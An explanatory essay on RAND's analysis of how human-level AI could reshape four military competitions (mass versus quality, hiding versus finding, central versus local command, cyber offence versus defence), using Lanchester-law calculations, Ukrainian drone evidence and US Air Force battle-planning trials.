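# RAND's "An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?": how AI could change warfare and the US–China military balance

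## What the RAND paper asks, what it assumes and whom it disagrees with

"An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?" is a working paper released in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. It is about how warfare would change if human brainpower no longer limited military operations. Armed forces have never had enough trained people to study every satellite image, fly every aircraft they might want to build or think through every plan before the enemy moves. If AI could do that mental work in quantity, commanders might want different weapons, different headquarters and different ways of hiding and attacking. The question matters most for the United States and China, whose military balance RAND's researchers have in mind.

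In January 2026 RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which appears to be the successor to the 2025 working paper. Seven people wrote the report: Zachary Burdette, Dwight Phillips, Jacob L. Heim, Edward Geist, Karl P. Mueller, David R. Frelinger and Chad Heitzenrater. Jim Mitre, a RAND colleague, was not one of them, though a separate collection by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, includes a paper by Mueller. Working papers circulate early results for comment, so some of the 2025 findings may differ from those in the report. Outside accounts describe the framework and conclusions of the 2026 report.

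### An old phrase under suspicion

A revolution in military affairs is a change in how armed forces fight, brought about by combining new technology with new organisation and ways of operating. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, divides it into four components: technology, systems, operations and organisation. A better algorithm provides only the technology. Someone still has to build it into equipment, work out how to fight with that equipment, and reorganise units and careers to suit.

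Soviet officers, above all Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, first theorised about a revolution in military affairs in the 1970s and 1980s. American strategists took up the idea enthusiastically in the 1990s. Wirtz (2025) recalls in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that they saw the revolution in the arrival of information technology in military establishments. In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" that would link sensors, command networks and precision weapons so that a force could see the battlefield, assess targets and assign weapons to them rapidly. The wider programme was called network-centric warfare.

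The revolution in military affairs did not deliver what its advocates had promised. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, repeats one commentator's verdict that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war, the old term for a commander's uncertainty about what is happening. That disappointment has hurt the reputation of the phrase "revolution in military affairs" ever since. An article carried by both CSET and Lawfare concedes that some defence professionals think the phrase belongs in the 1990s, but defends the framework as a tool for thinking about AI. The defence is fair, because the framework's four components can be used to test whether a change is a revolution, and near-perfect knowledge was only one forecast that its advocates made. Still, anyone who now predicts that AI will remove commanders' uncertainty is repeating that forecast about a new technology, and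 should explain why it would come true this time.

### Four competitions instead of scenarios

Burdette and colleagues at RAND split war into four "building block" competitions, basic contests that recur across campaigns, rather than judging AI's effect on war as a whole. The contests are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each, they ask which side AI favours. They offer this as a framework and a preliminary assessment, meant to make a loose debate more systematic.

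The alternative futures are the two extremes of each contest. For quantity against quality, for example, the extremes are a force of many adequate aircraft and a force of a few superb ones. Neither the report's abstract nor the detailed account in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* mentions narrated scenarios with a date, a crisis and a sequence of battles.

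The paper analyzes contests between two sides because nearly every military use of AI has a counterpart on the other side. Software that merges satellite images with radar returns helps whoever is searching, while software that directs decoys and fake radio traffic helps whoever is being hunted. A planner therefore learns very little from a list of impressive applications, because the balance after both sides have used the technology is what matters. Framing the problem as a contest forces the analyst to estimate that balance.

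Judging the four contests separately does not produce a forecast of who would win a war, because the contests affect each other. A large force of cheap drones is less useful if the enemy can find it on the ground, and a decentralised command suffers if an intruder has corrupted the software that local units rely on. The four contests also don't cover every part of war. Supply has no contest of its own, although another RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found that China's official military media repeatedly discuss the use of AI in logistics.

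AI can enter any of the four contests by several routes, which call for different things from the machine:

- Insight is the drawing of conclusions from data, as when a program fuses the output of many sensors into one picture.
- Autonomy means that a machine acts without a person steering it. A pilotless fighter is the obvious case.
- Management is the coordination of many moving parts at once, such as a swarm of decoys whose movements must fit the gaps between satellite passes.
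- Decision support leaves the choice with a commander and improves the options. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a case from Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, where an AI system had the task of building courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff draws up for its commander.

A force that uses AI only for decision support can move no faster than people can read and approve what the AI produces. A force that relies on autonomy can move faster and operate more machines than it has pilots, but it has to trust software in places where nobody can correct it. Much of the disagreement about how far AI will change war arises because some people have decision support in mind and others have autonomy in mind.

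### What RAND takes for granted

The argument assumes that AI performs at human level across a wide range of mental tasks, that the laws of physics and the limits of available information still apply, that both sides have advanced AI, and that the enemy adapts to how the other side uses it.

RAND has argued for the human-level assumption elsewhere, in its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd define AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. They consider such systems technically credible but don't say when they might arrive. They argue that a government that ruled out such systems would have no ideas ready if it turned out to be wrong. That is a good reason to study the possibility, but it doesn't tell us how likely it is. RAND's military findings are likewise best read as claims about what follows *if*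 machines can do most of the thinking.

"An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?" assumes, according to ScienceBlog, that even a superintelligent machine cannot analyse information it does not have. This assumption shapes the paper's findings more than any other. If thinking is no longer a bottleneck, how well a force fights will depend on what it can see, build, fuel and move. Several of the paper's conclusions follow almost directly from this assumption. AI can benefit a hider because the searcher runs out of data before it runs out of intelligence, and local commanders keep a role because they know things that headquarters does not. A critic could reply that a sufficiently good analyst needs less data because it can infer a great deal from faint traces. How far that is true against an opponent who plants false traces is an open question, and probably the most important one in the dispute.

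The claim that both sides will have advanced AI fits what Chinese officers write. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles, published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 publications linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They found a sustained effort to bring AI into "kill chains", the sequences of steps from detecting a target to striking it, under a modernisation policy that Xi Jinping set out in 2020. The Chinese writers worry about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. They also expect adversaries to use AI against them, which supports RAND's picture of an adaptive enemy. The articles are a good reason not to plan on China ignoring AI, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, journal articles show what an army hopes for more reliably than what it can do. How far China trails in AI is a separate question.

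By assuming that both sides have advanced AI, the RAND team sets aside the possibility that one country gets it first and wins before the other catches up. Readers can therefore learn little from the findings about a period when only one country has it.

### How close the machines are

Evidence on the human-level assumption comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, where length is how long skilled people need for the task. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.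 On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

RAND's premise is no longer speculative for a large class of mental work. The gaps are in tasks without clear right answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works well when a computer can check the result and poorly when success is vague or slow to appear. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower base.

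Combat mostly provides vague and slow feedback. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, while a plan of attack gets one trial, and nobody learns how the rejected plan would have fared. An enemy also changes its behaviour because someone is looking for it, which a software bug does not do. Training data are scarce because major wars are rare and the next one will involve weapons that the last one lacked. A 50 percent success rate is a convention for measuring models, but no commander would accept it for telling a missile launcher from a school bus.

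The assumption is therefore better supported for some of RAND's contests than for others. Cyber operations consist largely of reading and writing code, which is close to what METR measures. Scheduling, routing and controlling decoys have goals that a computer can at least partly score. The METR results support the assumption least for judging an opposing general's intentions, which has no such goal.

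There is now some wartime evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. They conclude that AI is now central to American warfighting. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees strategic air power failing again in the war on Iran, with or without AI. Both can be right, because software may help a headquarters work through targets faster without making bombing any better at forcing a government to give in.

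### Three expectations

One school of thought expects AI to make the battlefield transparent and to favour whichever side leads in it. Modern forces collect far more data than their analysts can use, and the Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* describes AI that can lift the fog of war by fusing and distilling this data in conflicts where "speed is king". On this view, the side that sees and decides first also shoots first, and each successful strike leaves the enemy with fewer sensors and weapons. The strongest version of this view is about AGI, which Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 might bring a large first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mitre works at RAND, so the institution has no single position on this.

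"An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?" (2026) expects AI to favour deception and mass, meaning large numbers of weapons or vehicles rather than a few very capable ones. It also expects the survival of mission command, in which senior commanders set the aim and local commanders decide how to reach it, and suggests that AI could in time help cyber defenders more than attackers. The War on the Rocks essay on the "fog of systems" shares its doubts that AI will make the battlefield transparent, and predicts that AI will thicken the fog of war, partly by making deception better and more plentiful. The Atlantic Council paper is in the opposing camp on transparency, but it also favours uncrewed systems cheap enough to lose. The two camps disagree mainly over whether better analysis can outpace better concealment when opposing militaries have the same tools.

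Others expect institutions and politics to keep the effect small for now. King (2023), in *AI At War*, noted a widespread belief that AI will transform war as gunpowder, tanks, aircraft and the atomic bomb did. A doubter could object that technology is only the first of the four components of a military revolution, and that it can advance quickly without organisational change. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks to the rapid change the Pentagon has called for. Steckler describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, but questions how quickly a large peacetime bureaucracy can follow.

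RAND's researchers accept much of this. According to ScienceBlog, they see exploiting AI as an organisational challenge as much as a technological one, and expect forces that only add AI to their existing methods to lose to forces that rethink those methods. A sceptic could agree with all their findings about the four contests and still predict that the American military of the next decade will look much like today's.

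## Whether AI favours many cheap weapons over a few excellent ones

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very good aircraft and relied on their quality to offset an enemy's larger fleet. An F-35 fighter costs around $80 million. Burdette and colleagues at RAND think AI undermines this policy, and ScienceBlog explains their argument using two terms. "Precise mass" is political scientist Michael Horowitz's term for cheap weapons, such as one-way attack drones, that strike as accurately as expensive cruise missiles. "Affordable mass" refers to the savings from leaving out the pilot. An uncrewed aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and no pilot has to train on it. An air force can store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally.

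Cheap electronics explain much of the gain in accuracy. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, puts the price of a GPS receiver at 0.13 percent of its 1980 level and describes similar falls for cameras and data storage. AI makes a narrower contribution by letting a weapon navigate and recognise a target without a person steering it. It might also let hundreds of weapons divide up targets among themselves. RAND's claim about numbers depends heavily on that division of targets because of the mathematical model behind the claim.

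### Why numbers count twice

The model comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked it out during the First World War. Suppose that Q high-quality aircraft fight N simple ones. Each high-quality aircraft destroys enemies at a rate q, and each simple one at a rate n. If everyone can shoot at everyone, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dQ/dt = −nN

dN/dt = −qQ

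Dividing one equation by the other gives dQ/dN = nN/qQ, or qQ dQ = nN dN. Integrating both sides shows that qQ² − nN² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers squared wins. This is the Lanchester square law. Numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles the shots it fires and also halves the risk to each of its aircraft, since the enemy's fire is spread over twice as many targets.

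In RAND's example, 300 excellent jets fight 950 simpler aircraft, and each jet is nine times as lethal as its opponents. Each side's strength is its relative lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives 9 × 300² = 810,000 for the jets and 950² = 902,500 for the simpler aircraft. The simpler force wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference.

ScienceBlog says the jets kill nine aircraft for every jet lost, but in the model the nine means that each jet kills nine times as fast as each opponent. Because the jets are outnumbered about three to one, they start by destroying only 2.8 aircraft for each jet lost, and they average 2.2 over the whole battle. If they kept up nine kills per loss, they would destroy all 950 opponents and lose about 106 jets.

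The 9-to-1 figure comes from a comparison of two fighters in 1945. RAND's researchers estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. Offsetting an advantage in quality takes only its square root in numbers, so three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough. The researchers suggest that a ninefold advantage in quality is about as large as any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

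A single wartime comparison, between the Mustang and the Me 262, is weak evidence that the ratio has an upper limit. Mustang pilots could see the Me 262 and shoot at it, and they often caught it near its airfield, where it had to slow down to land. A stealth aircraft that its enemies cannot detect faces almost no return fire, so the ratio has no obvious upper limit in that case.

### What leaving out the pilot buys

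RAND's researchers estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. With equal budgets, the robotic aircraft would outnumber the J-20s by 4.7 to 1, which under the square law could offset a lethality advantage of up to about 22 to 1 (4.7 squared, calculated here from RAND's price ratio). At the same prices, the 950 simple aircraft in the example would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, so the winning side would have spent about a third less than the side with 300 jets. ScienceBlog notes that without the savings from autonomy, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more overall.

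However, this comparison overstates the cheap aircraft's price advantage. It sets a robotic aircraft against a crewed one, but the 300 superb jets in the example are also autonomous, and removing the cockpit makes an excellent aircraft cheaper too. Missiles narrow the price gap further, because a good air-to-air missile costs the same whichever aircraft carries it. If the simple aircraft costs 1 unit, the excellent one costs 4.7, and each carries missiles worth half a unit, the price ratio falls from 4.7 to about 3.5. At equal spending, the lethality advantage that greater numbers can offset then falls from 22-fold to 12-fold.

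Limited ammunition can also help the larger force. If the 300 jets carry four missiles each and half of the missiles hit, they destroy 600 aircraft and have nothing left to fire at the other 350. Lanchester's equations omit this effect because they assume unlimited ammunition.

### When the square law fails

The square law assumes that every aircraft can find a target and switch to a new one as soon as the old one falls. When shooters must fire blindly into an area or search for each enemy separately, their kills depend on how many targets are present as well as on how many of them are shooting. The equations become dQ/dt = −nQN and dN/dt = −qQN, and the same division gives Lanchester's linear law, in which qQ − nN is constant. A side's strength is now proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so equal spending at RAND's prices offsets a lethality advantage of only 4.7 to 1.

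Tanks that fight in full view of each other fit the square law. Artillery fire at an area, duels in which opponents meet one at a time, and hunts for hidden enemies are closer to the linear law. Air combat over the western Pacific could resemble either. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to favour large numbers of weapons and also to help forces hide, but the harder both sides are to find, the less an advantage in numbers is worth. If mainly the cheap force is hard to find, perhaps because some of its aircraft serve as decoys, it benefits from both its numbers and its concealment.

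Distance has a similar effect. An air force cannot launch 950 aircraft at once from a few runways, and short-range aircraft may have to come in groups, depending on the bases and tankers available. Under the square law, this is a severe disadvantage because each group fights the whole enemy force alone.

ScienceBlog says that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". These variations on RAND's example, calculated from the two laws, show how easily the result reverses:

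| What changes | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 950 against 300, advantage 9 to 1, square law | Simple aircraft | 304 |
| 850 simple aircraft instead of 950 | Superb jets | 99 |
| Lethality advantage of 11 to 1 | Superb jets | 89 |
| The 950 arrive in two equal waves | Superb jets | 200 |
| Linear law instead of square law | Superb jets | 194 |

Jamming that halves the effectiveness of each simple aircraft halves the force's strength, while jamming that keeps half of the aircraft out of the fight cuts the force's strength to a quarter.

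Davis's deeper objection is that Lanchester's laws describe continuous fire, such as gunfire, whereas missiles and drones arrive in salvos that a defender can shoot down. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, derived separate equations for salvos. In simplified form, a side's losses equal the number of accurate missiles it fails to intercept, divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one ship. If ten ships can each stop four missiles and each sink after two hits, they can stop a salvo of 40 accurate missiles, but a salvo of 60 would sink all ten.

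Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed force could destroy a stronger fleet if it landed the first effective salvo, although he had set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships. His finding supports RAND's preference for numbers without relying on the square law. It also makes cheap defences very important, because more interceptors raise the threshold an attack has to cross. NATO tried one such defence, an AI-powered anti-drone system called Merops, in a live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025 (pictured in Steckler).

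A force can use many weapons without massing its troops. Davis argues that troops who gather within reach of cheap drones attract more sensors and more strikes, so they should disperse and come together only briefly to take or hold an objective. In his account, Lanchester's case for concentration applies only after a force has suppressed the enemy's drones in that area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine* argues that long-range weapons let units concentrate their fire while staying dispersed.

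### What Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of cheap precision weapons. Davis reports that Ukraine can afford to produce four million drones a year. Many are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed. More than 130 of these can be bought for the price of one American Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 times the effect, at over four times the range. An army can therefore accept a loss rate for these drones that would be unacceptable for crewed aircraft. Such drones reportedly caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

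But most of this success depended on human pilots, so it is better evidence for cheap drones than for AI. A pilot needs a radio link, which a jammer near the target can break in the last seconds of the flight. Valle (2026) explains in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, that jamming is pushing both the technology and its users towards AI. Pilots still fly the drones by hand, but neural networks recognise objects and steer the final stretch. Russia is moving in the same direction. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) describes the Z-16E, a Russian reconnaissance drone that is part of the Lancet family of attack drones. Its software automatically detects, identifies and tracks targets.

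Autonomy was spreading in autumn 2026. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, in *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), reported growing use of AI-guided drones and discussed why jamming may be becoming less effective. Мартищенко, in the Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»*, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that detects a target from a kilometre away, possibly before the pilot has seen it. According to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, both armies in Ukraine now use AI-powered drones, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warns that software could take the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

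People are still heavily involved. In August 2026 Steckler found that drone autonomy still required significant work from pilots, and in September the news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Valle notes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. Power is another constraint. Davis calculated in 2025 that a small drone carrying a top-end AI chip and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds, and most drones left the analysis to a computer on the ground.

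Evidence from Ukraine therefore strongly supports precise mass, but it supports affordable mass much less. An army that needs a trained person for most drones still has to pay for training, even if each operator costs less to train than a fighter pilot. The war also has not shown hundreds of aircraft dividing targets among themselves, as the square law requires. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a commentary on the war, expects platoon- or even battalion-sized groups of machines that coordinate without people, but only over time.

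The war in Ukraine also provides little evidence about fighting at Pacific distances. The newest export version of the Lancet flies 45 kilometres, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An aircraft that can cross it, fight and return needs a larger engine, more fuel and better navigation, which raise its price.

### The case for excellent aircraft

Cheap weapons cannot reach some targets. Military Strategy Magazine describes a 2026 report in which the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, called for 200 B-21 stealth bombers and 300 F-47 fighters. The Air Force plans to buy 100 B-21s and 185 F-47s. The institute wants to deny an enemy "sanctuaries", places from which it can operate safely. The American commander in the Indo-Pacific has also told Congress that he would favour 200 B-21s, partly for strikes that penetrate enemy defences. The magazine's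 contributor objects to this as a doctrinaire focus on exquisite stealth aircraft. Still, a bomber that destroys a hundred drones in storage prevents the enemy from using their numbers in battle.

AI can also improve expensive aircraft. The Cipher Brief's *The Global Race to Produce AI-Driven War Machines* describes a mock dogfight between an AI-controlled F-16, with then Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall on board, and an aircraft flown by a human pilot. The two came within 1,000 feet of each other. If software flies well, an air force can put it in its best aircraft too, so the gap in quality between those and cheaper aircraft may not shrink.

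Even if RAND is right that numbers win, the United States could be unwise to compete on numbers, because China may be able to build the larger force. RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary, argues that a war fought mainly by machines would favour the country that can build AI-powered robots by the million, and that today this is China. Steckler points out that American mass production of autonomous drones would also depend on replacing Chinese components for which no alternatives yet exist.

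Few people propose buying only one kind of weapon, so the main disagreement is over how to divide the money. The Mitchell Institute (2021) recommended cheap reusable drones in addition to F-35s and B-21s, for missions too dangerous for crewed aircraft. RAND's recommendation is also milder than ScienceBlog's headline about expendable robots. Burdette and colleagues advise the American military to "look for ways to use AI" that exploit mass, which leaves room for some very capable aircraft.

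### What would settle the dispute

Records of losses could show which of Lanchester's laws fits. Under the square law, a force's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Under the linear law, they also rise with the number of its own aircraft in the fight. Ukraine and Russia have fought enough drone engagements to test the laws for short-range weapons, although Hughes's equations may fit many of those engagements better than either law.

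Nobody has comparable data for jet aircraft over the Pacific, so large exercises would have to provide it. An air force could send dozens of uncrewed jets against a smaller number of its best fighters, from bases at realistic distances and under heavy jamming. It would need to count how many arrive together, how many waste shots on the same target, and how many keep fighting after they lose contact with their operators.

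The price of an uncrewed jet with the range, sensors and missiles for that fight matters just as much. If an excellent aircraft costs less than three times as much as the jet, equal spending buys too few jets to overcome a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality, even under the square law.

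## Finding targets, commanding forces and defending networks

Under Lanchester's laws, a large force has an advantage only if it can find targets for its weapons. RAND's other three contests are about information: whether a force can find its enemy, which commanders know enough to make decisions, and whether intruders can get into a military network.

### Hiding and finding

Many American strategists have expected forces trying to find their enemies to gain the advantage over those trying to hide. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, recall Admiral Owens's prediction that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". In the 1990s General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, expected armed forces to be able to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface by about 2025. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications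 of AI-Induced Fog of War*, quotes a more recent prediction by Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, that hiding will be far more difficult, if not impossible, in a world that is becoming "one giant sensor".

There is a good argument that AI will help searchers more than hiders. A missile launcher gives off heat, reflects radar, exchanges radio messages and needs trucks to bring it fuel. A searcher may need only one or two of these traces to find it, so its crew has to conceal them all. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence study, judged AI better and much faster than people at picking out objects in a cluttered scene. It also warned that AI is easy to fool, and RAND's argument that AI could favour hiders starts from that weakness.

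Geist and Blumenthal both worked at RAND in 2019, when they used the term "fog of war machines" for software that plans deception automatically. Geist went on to write a book about AI and nuclear war, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), and is one of the seven authors of RAND's 2026 report. The report therefore develops a case that one of its authors had made for years, and the earlier work does not count as independent support. The emphasis has changed, though. The 2019 article drew on deepfakes, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve with practice. The 2026 version, as ScienceBlog describes it, resembles the software that manages a battle, applied to deception. Such a system might work like this:

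1. The software models how the army's own units look to cameras, radar and radio receivers. The hider can measure its own vehicles as often as it likes, while the finder has to work from noisy and possibly false data.
2. It schedules real movements for gaps in the enemy's coverage, such as the time between two satellite passes.
3. It directs physical and electronic decoys, and generates false radio traffic to go with them.
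4. It exposes some real units at chosen moments. An enemy who has learned to ignore a group of decoys can no longer do so once a real launcher has fired from among them.

The software then repeats the process as the situation changes, looking for the plan that would confuse the enemy most, given the decoys, fuel and time available. The hider does not have to make anything invisible. Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy has no clean examples for learning to tell real traffic from fake.

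Armies have rarely planned deception so systematically. British planners in the Second World War convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Calais instead of Normandy, but one historical study compared their methods to those of students planning a hoax. Commanders have also been reluctant to commit troops and equipment to a trick that is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Software could make deception more routine and reduce the resources it requires, but the enemy could still see through it.

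RAND also gives a mathematical reason to expect the hider to do well. Much of the work in fusing sensor data is deciding which reports come from the same object. Suppose three sensors each see the same ten vehicles. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first sensor's reports with the second's, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three sets. Mathematicians have had an efficient method for matching two lists since the 1950s, despite the number of possibilities. But finding the best match among three or more lists is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the lists.

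NP-hardness supports RAND's argument less than it may appear to, because it concerns the worst cases and many real cases are easy. Ten vehicles spread over a desert are simple to tell apart, and a commander who wants to hit one of them does not need the best possible match for all ten. The hider can try to create hard cases by crowding lookalikes together, but it has to guess what the finder's sensors detect. If the decoys are cold and the finder has a heat sensor that the hider does not know about, the finder can easily tell the real vehicles from the decoys. The hider also has to schedule hundreds of decoys, which may be just as hard to solve exactly.

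Missing information is a better reason to doubt that the finder will win. Suppose that one of ten suspicious objects is a real launcher and the rest are decoys, and that a sensor reacts to a real launcher 90 percent of the time and to a decoy 30 percent of the time. Each detection by a new, independent sensor then triples the odds that an object is real, from 1:9 to 1:3, then to 1:1, and after three detections to 3:1, a 75 percent chance. But if the decoys set off every sensor as often as the launcher does, the odds stay at 1:9, no matter how many sensors are used or how intelligent the software is.

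The contest therefore depends largely on how well decoys fool different kinds of sensor. Another RAND report gives the finder some hope. It found that adversarial attacks, which alter an object's appearance so that AI misreads it, are hard to carry out against American military systems because the attacker must know a great deal about them. It also found that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the danger further, but that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective. A finder with enough cheap precise weapons could also shoot at all ten objects, in which case the hider gains only if a decoy costs less than the weapon that destroys it.

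China's armed forces already train to deceive AI. Singer and Graham, in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), describe a night exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at decoy guns and imitated signatures, and appeared to have wiped out the Red force's artillery. Firing revealed Blue's positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The account comes from the winning commander in a staged exercise, so it is better evidence of what the PLA practises than of how often such deception would work.

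The PLA's plans go beyond decoys. An article in its official newspaper in May 2025 called for simultaneous attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Troops would feed false or corrupted data to the enemy's sensors, exploit weaknesses in its models, and strike its data centres or swamp them with electronic noise. Chinese researchers are also working on ways to see through decoys, and Defense One mentions a 2024 study of how underwater drones could recognise and ignore acoustic ones. The Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* warns that two decades of fighting irregular opponents have left American forces out of practice.

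Deceiving an enemy's targeting software can also kill bystanders. Corn, a law professor and former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, asks who is responsible if a fog of war machine convinces an attacker that troops are where civilians live. The same problem arose on D-Day, when the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a guide to the law of armed conflict, anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of that control. The manual also suggests that a deceiver may bear some responsibility for foreseeable harm.

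Corn doubts that misleading an enemy amounts to controlling its weapons. Treating it as control could also excuse the attacker from its own duty to take precautions. The law is therefore unsettled, and software may soon choose false locations faster than lawyers could review them. Armies could program the software never to suggest a populated place, but they would lose some of their most believable decoy sites.

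Even if AI makes forces easier to hide, it may not favour defenders. Geist and Blumenthal point out that deception sometimes helps the attacker, and that it does not protect forces from the attacks that hit them. In a war over Taiwan, mobile missile launchers on the Chinese mainland would have many places to hide, whereas an invasion fleet would have to cross open water and American aircraft would depend on fixed runways. A fog of war machine might conceal which shelters on an air base hold aircraft, but it could not conceal the base. Geist and Blumenthal also expect better deception to make governments more nervous in peacetime, because neither side could be sure what the other was hiding.

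### Central and local command

According to ScienceBlog, RAND's researchers think mission command, in which local commanders decide how to carry out their orders, will survive because its main constraint is information, which AI cannot supply through more reasoning. For example, a unit at the front may know that a bridge is down, while only headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming. The researchers don't expect armies to hand local commanders' decisions to a central AI that plans the whole campaign, or to let swarms of machines decide everything for themselves.

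Suppose a missile launcher has a 50 percent chance of moving in any ten-minute period. A headquarters that plans a perfect strike from a 20-minute-old report will find the launcher still there only 25 percent of the time. A local commander who can see the launcher now does much better, even if they make the right decision only 60 percent of the time.

The example depends on the delay. Armies delegate partly because no general could absorb reports from a thousand units, and AI may remove that limit. If every sensor also sent its data to headquarters instantly, superiors would know much of what local commanders know and would be tempted to take over. RAND's answer is therefore most convincing when the enemy can cut or jam communications, as the PLA plans to do. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, argues that AI can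 strengthen local command by passing on only the information an officer needs. In its example, an officer requests a strike on a suspected artillery position while analysts at headquarters are still assessing the wider situation.

Pfaff (2026), also at the War College, argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI redistributes thinking between people and machines as well as speeding it up. Machines sort the data and propose explanations, while staff officers spend more of their time testing those explanations and deciding what risks to take. With AI, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed only 20 people for targeting work that had required far more during the Iraq War.

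Pfaff takes the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data and computing power can help to solve a puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, but more data may not help with a mystery, such as an enemy's intentions. Relevant new information can even widen the range of plausible probabilities. An officer may therefore have all the available information and still not know whether to trust a machine's interpretation of it. Pfaff mentions an image classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background. A fog-of-war machine could exploit this kind of shortcut.

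Pfaff's argument suggests that RAND's explanation is incomplete. Getting the right facts to the right officer solves only part of the problem if the officer cannot judge the software's analysis of them. Pfaff is not arguing for replacing mission command, and wants to design AI systems that support it.

The best-known test of AI in this role took place in Las Vegas in 2025, at a unit of Nellis Air Force Base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account for the Air Force, describes how six industry teams and one from the unit worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated war. Their tools had to draw up courses of action that accounted for fuel, timing, routes and risk. The tools took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes typically for people. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans workable, compared with 48 percent of the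 people's plans.

This comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Richards and Arrington add that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and converted written material before the software received the problem, and that the developers had only two weeks. One of the operators called some of the AI plans "80% solutions", good enough to build on.

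An earlier round of the same series had gone less well. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. The later simulation did not fully include weather, and its organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Its 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that AI had stopped making such mistakes.

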